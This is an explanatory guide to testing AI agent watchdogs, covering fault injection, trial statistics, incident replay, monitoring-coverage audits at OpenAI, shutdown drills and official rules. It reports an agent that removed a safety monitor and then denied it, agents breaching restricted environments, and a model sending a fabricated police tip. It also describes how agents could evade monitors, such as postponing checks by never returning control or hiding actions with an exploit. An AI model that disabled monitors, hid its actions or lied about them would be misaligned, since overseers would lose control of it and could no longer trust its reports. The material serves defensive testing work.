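For each trial, the tester records whether the watchdog detected the fault, how long detection took, and what kept running afterwards. Times are measured from when the fault is injected, not from the first alert. Suppose a tester makes a tool hang at 14:00. The watchdog raises an alarm at 14:20 and kills the agent a minute later, but a simulation the agent had started on another machine runs until 16:40. The watchdog's log would show a stop after 21 minutes, although part of the run lasted 2 hours 40 minutes. The time of the last action should therefore come from records that neither the agent nor the watchdog writes, such as the storage service's log.

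Killing the checker and freezing it test different things. When a program dies, the operating system closes its connections, so other programs usually detect the failure quickly. A frozen program stops responding but keeps its connections open, so only a timeout reveals the problem. In the network test, the outage has to last longer than the lease, because a 10-minute outage won't test what happens when a 15-minute lease expires. The tester should then restore the link and check that the old agent's delayed writes fail.

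The planted instruction is the hardest to test, because a good model may ignore it, leaving no hijacking for the watchdog to catch. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. The agent is given a main task and a side task, but the side task's prompt is left out of the monitor's transcript, so the agent appears to have started the side task on its own. Runs in which the agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it are still useful for testing false alarms, since the watchdog shouldn't stop them.

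### Healthy runs

The test plan needs long runs with nothing wrong as well as runs with faults, because only the healthy runs can show how often the watchdog kills an agent by mistake. Without them, a watchdog that killed every agent after 20 minutes would do very well, since it would stop the hangs and loops. Some of the healthy runs should include the situations that most resemble faults, such as an overnight wait for approval.

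METR set its alarm threshold using healthy runs, in which the agent did only its main task. Its monitor scores each transcript between 0 and 1, and METR chose the threshold that flagged 5 per cent of these runs. That is convenient for research, but an operator who killed agents at that threshold would lose one healthy run in 20. The threshold might also not work for very long runs, because the six main tasks were estimated to take between 2 minutes and 4 hours. An operator who sets a threshold this way needs a second set of healthy runs to measure false kills, because the threshold was fitted to the first.

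The healthy runs also have to be as long as real ones. Suppose a watchdog checks agents every 10 minutes and stops them after one failed check. If 300 healthy runs of 10 minutes each produce no false failures, the false-failure rate could still be 1 per cent per check. Over the 72 checks of a 12-hour run, that rate would stop about half of healthy agents.

Running 300 agents for 12 hours each takes 3,600 hours, or $36,000 at $10 an hour. It is cheaper to run the new watchdog on real work in shadow mode, where it records each decision to stop an agent without carrying it out. A person then reviews each decision and judges whether the agent was faulty. Meanwhile, the agents need another safeguard, such as the old watchdog.

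### How many trials are enough

If a watchdog misses a share p of some kind of fault, and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches all n injected faults is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a miss, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The same formula gives the highest plausible rate of false kills after n healthy runs without one.

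| Trials | Failures seen | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If the watchdog misses nothing in 60 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. After a single miss, the tester would need 93 trials in total to establish the same upper limit. If the watchdog kills none of 300 healthy runs, its false-kill rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or ten lost runs a month for an operator with 1,000 monthly runs.

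Each kind of fault needs its own trials. If a tester divides 60 trials equally among the six faults, each fault gets only ten, and the watchdog could catch all ten paraphrased loops and still have a miss rate as high as 26 per cent. Running 60 trials for each fault would take 360 in total.

The trials also have to differ from one another, because hanging the same tool at the same point 60 times mostly tests a single case. Injecting the fault at random times and in different stages of the work covers more cases and gives a representative sample of delays. With 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 5 per cent of later delays will exceed the longest in 60 such trials, provided later faults resemble the injected ones.

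### Replaying past incidents

In a replay test, the tester runs the monitor on the record of a past incident, or recreates the situation, and checks whether the alarm comes in time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor, among the company's methods. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's claim that its upgraded system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the July breach of Hugging Face.

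Replaying a past incident is a good way to check that a known weakness hasn't returned, but it overstates how well the monitor will do on new incidents. Engineers usually know about the incident when they improve the monitor, so they may have fixed little more than what went wrong that time.

The record also contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 incidents occur, 60 conspicuous and 40 subtle. Existing safeguards catch 90 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, so the record holds 54 conspicuous incidents and 4 subtle ones. A new monitor that catches 95 per cent of conspicuous incidents and 20 per cent of subtle ones would score 90 per cent on this record but 65 per cent on all 100 incidents.

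Some incidents aren't recorded until long after they happen. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, mentions a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The tip went undetected for 72 days, so a replay set compiled in August would have left it out.

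A recorded agent can't respond to the watchdog, so a replay doesn't show whether an agent would look for another route when blocked. It also doesn't show whether people would act on the alert in time, which they failed to do in OpenAI's September incident.

An operator can get a fairer estimate of how well the monitor works by withholding some incidents from the engineers who tune it, and by reporting results separately for incidents that happened after the monitor was last changed. Testers can also alter old incidents, for example by having the agent send data out through a different tool.

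### Activity that never reaches the monitor

A monitor can catch faults only in the activity that reaches it. If a share c of the agents' activity reaches the monitor, and the monitor catches a share d of the faults in that activity, it catches c·d of all faults, assuming faults are spread evenly across the activity. With 80 per cent coverage and 95 per cent detection, it catches 76 per cent. An agent trying to avoid the monitor would use the uncovered routes, where even a perfect detector wouldn't help.

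*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an audit of monitoring coverage at OpenAI. One employee each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worked there from 21 July to 11 August, with access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts. They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' model use OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. The findings apply to the system as it was on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it.

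Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that the evaluators estimated roughly 75 to 94 per cent of certain internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for using its models. It excludes agents on an internal research service whose traffic volume METR couldn't determine, and it could be too high or too low. For internal Codex agents, the eligible share was 99.2 per cent. At the start of the exercise, the monitoring didn't cover reinforcement-learning training runs.

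"Eligible" traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor, but errors, bugs or overload could still prevent it. In an example from Bot Mutiny, the Codex monitor skipped the events in which an agent compacts its history to make room for more. The evaluators estimated that this left about 10 per cent of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. Monitored traffic would then have been about 89 per cent of the total, not 99.2, though the estimate is very uncertain because nobody had logged the necessary data. OpenAI staff had found the problem before the evaluators arrived and fixed it during the exercise.

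Another gap was that the monitor ran only when an agent returned control to its user, so agents "could indefinitely postpone being monitored by simply continuing to take actions". This matters especially for long-running agents, and tests on short tasks would probably miss it because every task soon ends and triggers the monitor. The evaluators couldn't check whether any agent had exploited the gap. They advised OpenAI to monitor agents every so many minutes or messages, and to confirm that the monitoring takes place.

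They also found ways for agents to defeat the monitor. One exploit would have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions, including the exploit itself. Two optional request settings turned off monitoring for new agents, although the monitor might catch an agent using them. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, also mentions an agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A test plan should therefore include attempts to disable the watchdog from inside the agent's environment.

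Reassuringly, information the evaluators saw suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2 per cent of requests, and with minor exceptions it received the same full trajectory as the agent. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim. The public account is a small part of a 61-page report, and OpenAI had the right to redact it. The Tribune reports that OpenAI now claims to monitor all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

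An operator can measure coverage by comparing the monitor's log of the calls it examined with the model provider's independent record of every model call. If the provider lists 50,000 calls and the monitor's log contains 46,000 of them, coverage is 92 per cent, and the operator can trace the 4,000 missing calls to find the gaps. The operator can also send a harmless marked request by every route an agent could take, such as a subagent or a scheduled job, and check that each one appears in the monitor's log. This can reveal a gap in a route that no agent has used yet.

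### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organizations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop, and that the drill must involve agents working as a team.

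Teams of agents can fail in ways that don't appear when each agent is tested alone. For example, a coordinating agent and its five subagents might each stop correctly in individual tests, but when they run together, the coordinator might replace subagents that stop before it does. Only a drill with the whole team would show whether this happens.

A realistic drill could use this team, with one job running on another machine and a task scheduled for every night. The operator gives the stop order at a time that the staff don't know in advance, then verifies two things:

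- **Access:** Testers try every login that the agents held, and each service should refuse it. An idle agent with a working login could resume at any time.
- **Activity:** Outside records should show no new model calls, tool calls or file changes. The testers need to watch for at least 24 hours, because the nightly task might start an agent again.

In one trial of the drill, the operator should send the agents no message and rely entirely on outside controls. According to the article, an agent's promise to stop means little if its tools still work. With a system like OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off model output, this trial would also show which scripts keep running. Another trial should begin with an alert at night, to also measure how long the staff take to give the order to stop.

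Few organizations will run enough drills to prove that a shutdown is reliable. Three drills without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent, by the same formula as before. Drills are mainly useful for finding forgotten logins and jobs that keep running after the shutdown, so the operator should repeat them after any change to the agents' tools or permissions.

### What official texts ask for

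*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is voluntary guidance published on 16 October 2026 by three US agencies: NIST, the federal standards institute; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" because of a recent executive order on terminology (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Its ten practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

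The guide recommends mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate agents. It also advises organizations to run drills and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. AI systems should attack the controls only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the guide recommends using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, and keeping logs that the agent can't touch.

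NIST's list of technical controls includes the ability to stop an agent but doesn't mention periodic renewal. The closest thing to renewal is a decision by management, which resembles a lease with no expiry date. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organizations should assess the risks before a run and start or resume it only when their leadership is satisfied.

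The guide also defines a "control incident" more narrowly than a watchdog designer would. The definition covers only uninstructed actions by the agent, and NIST counts actions caused by an attacker's planted text as instructed. A TechRadar writer calls this a blind spot. A test plan based on the definition alone would leave out hijacking.

The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill. Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* described it as a proposal in late October. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown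 of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a covered model, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention periodic renewal.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. It doesn't require that the system's permission to run expire unless somebody renews it. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants, but wouldn't normally include an agent that migrates code. The Act is binding, but these requirements don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect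 in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular suggested to IT Brew that operators use time-bound credentials, which cloud services already offer, so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". If the operator issues each new credential only after the agent passes a health check, the credential works as a lease.
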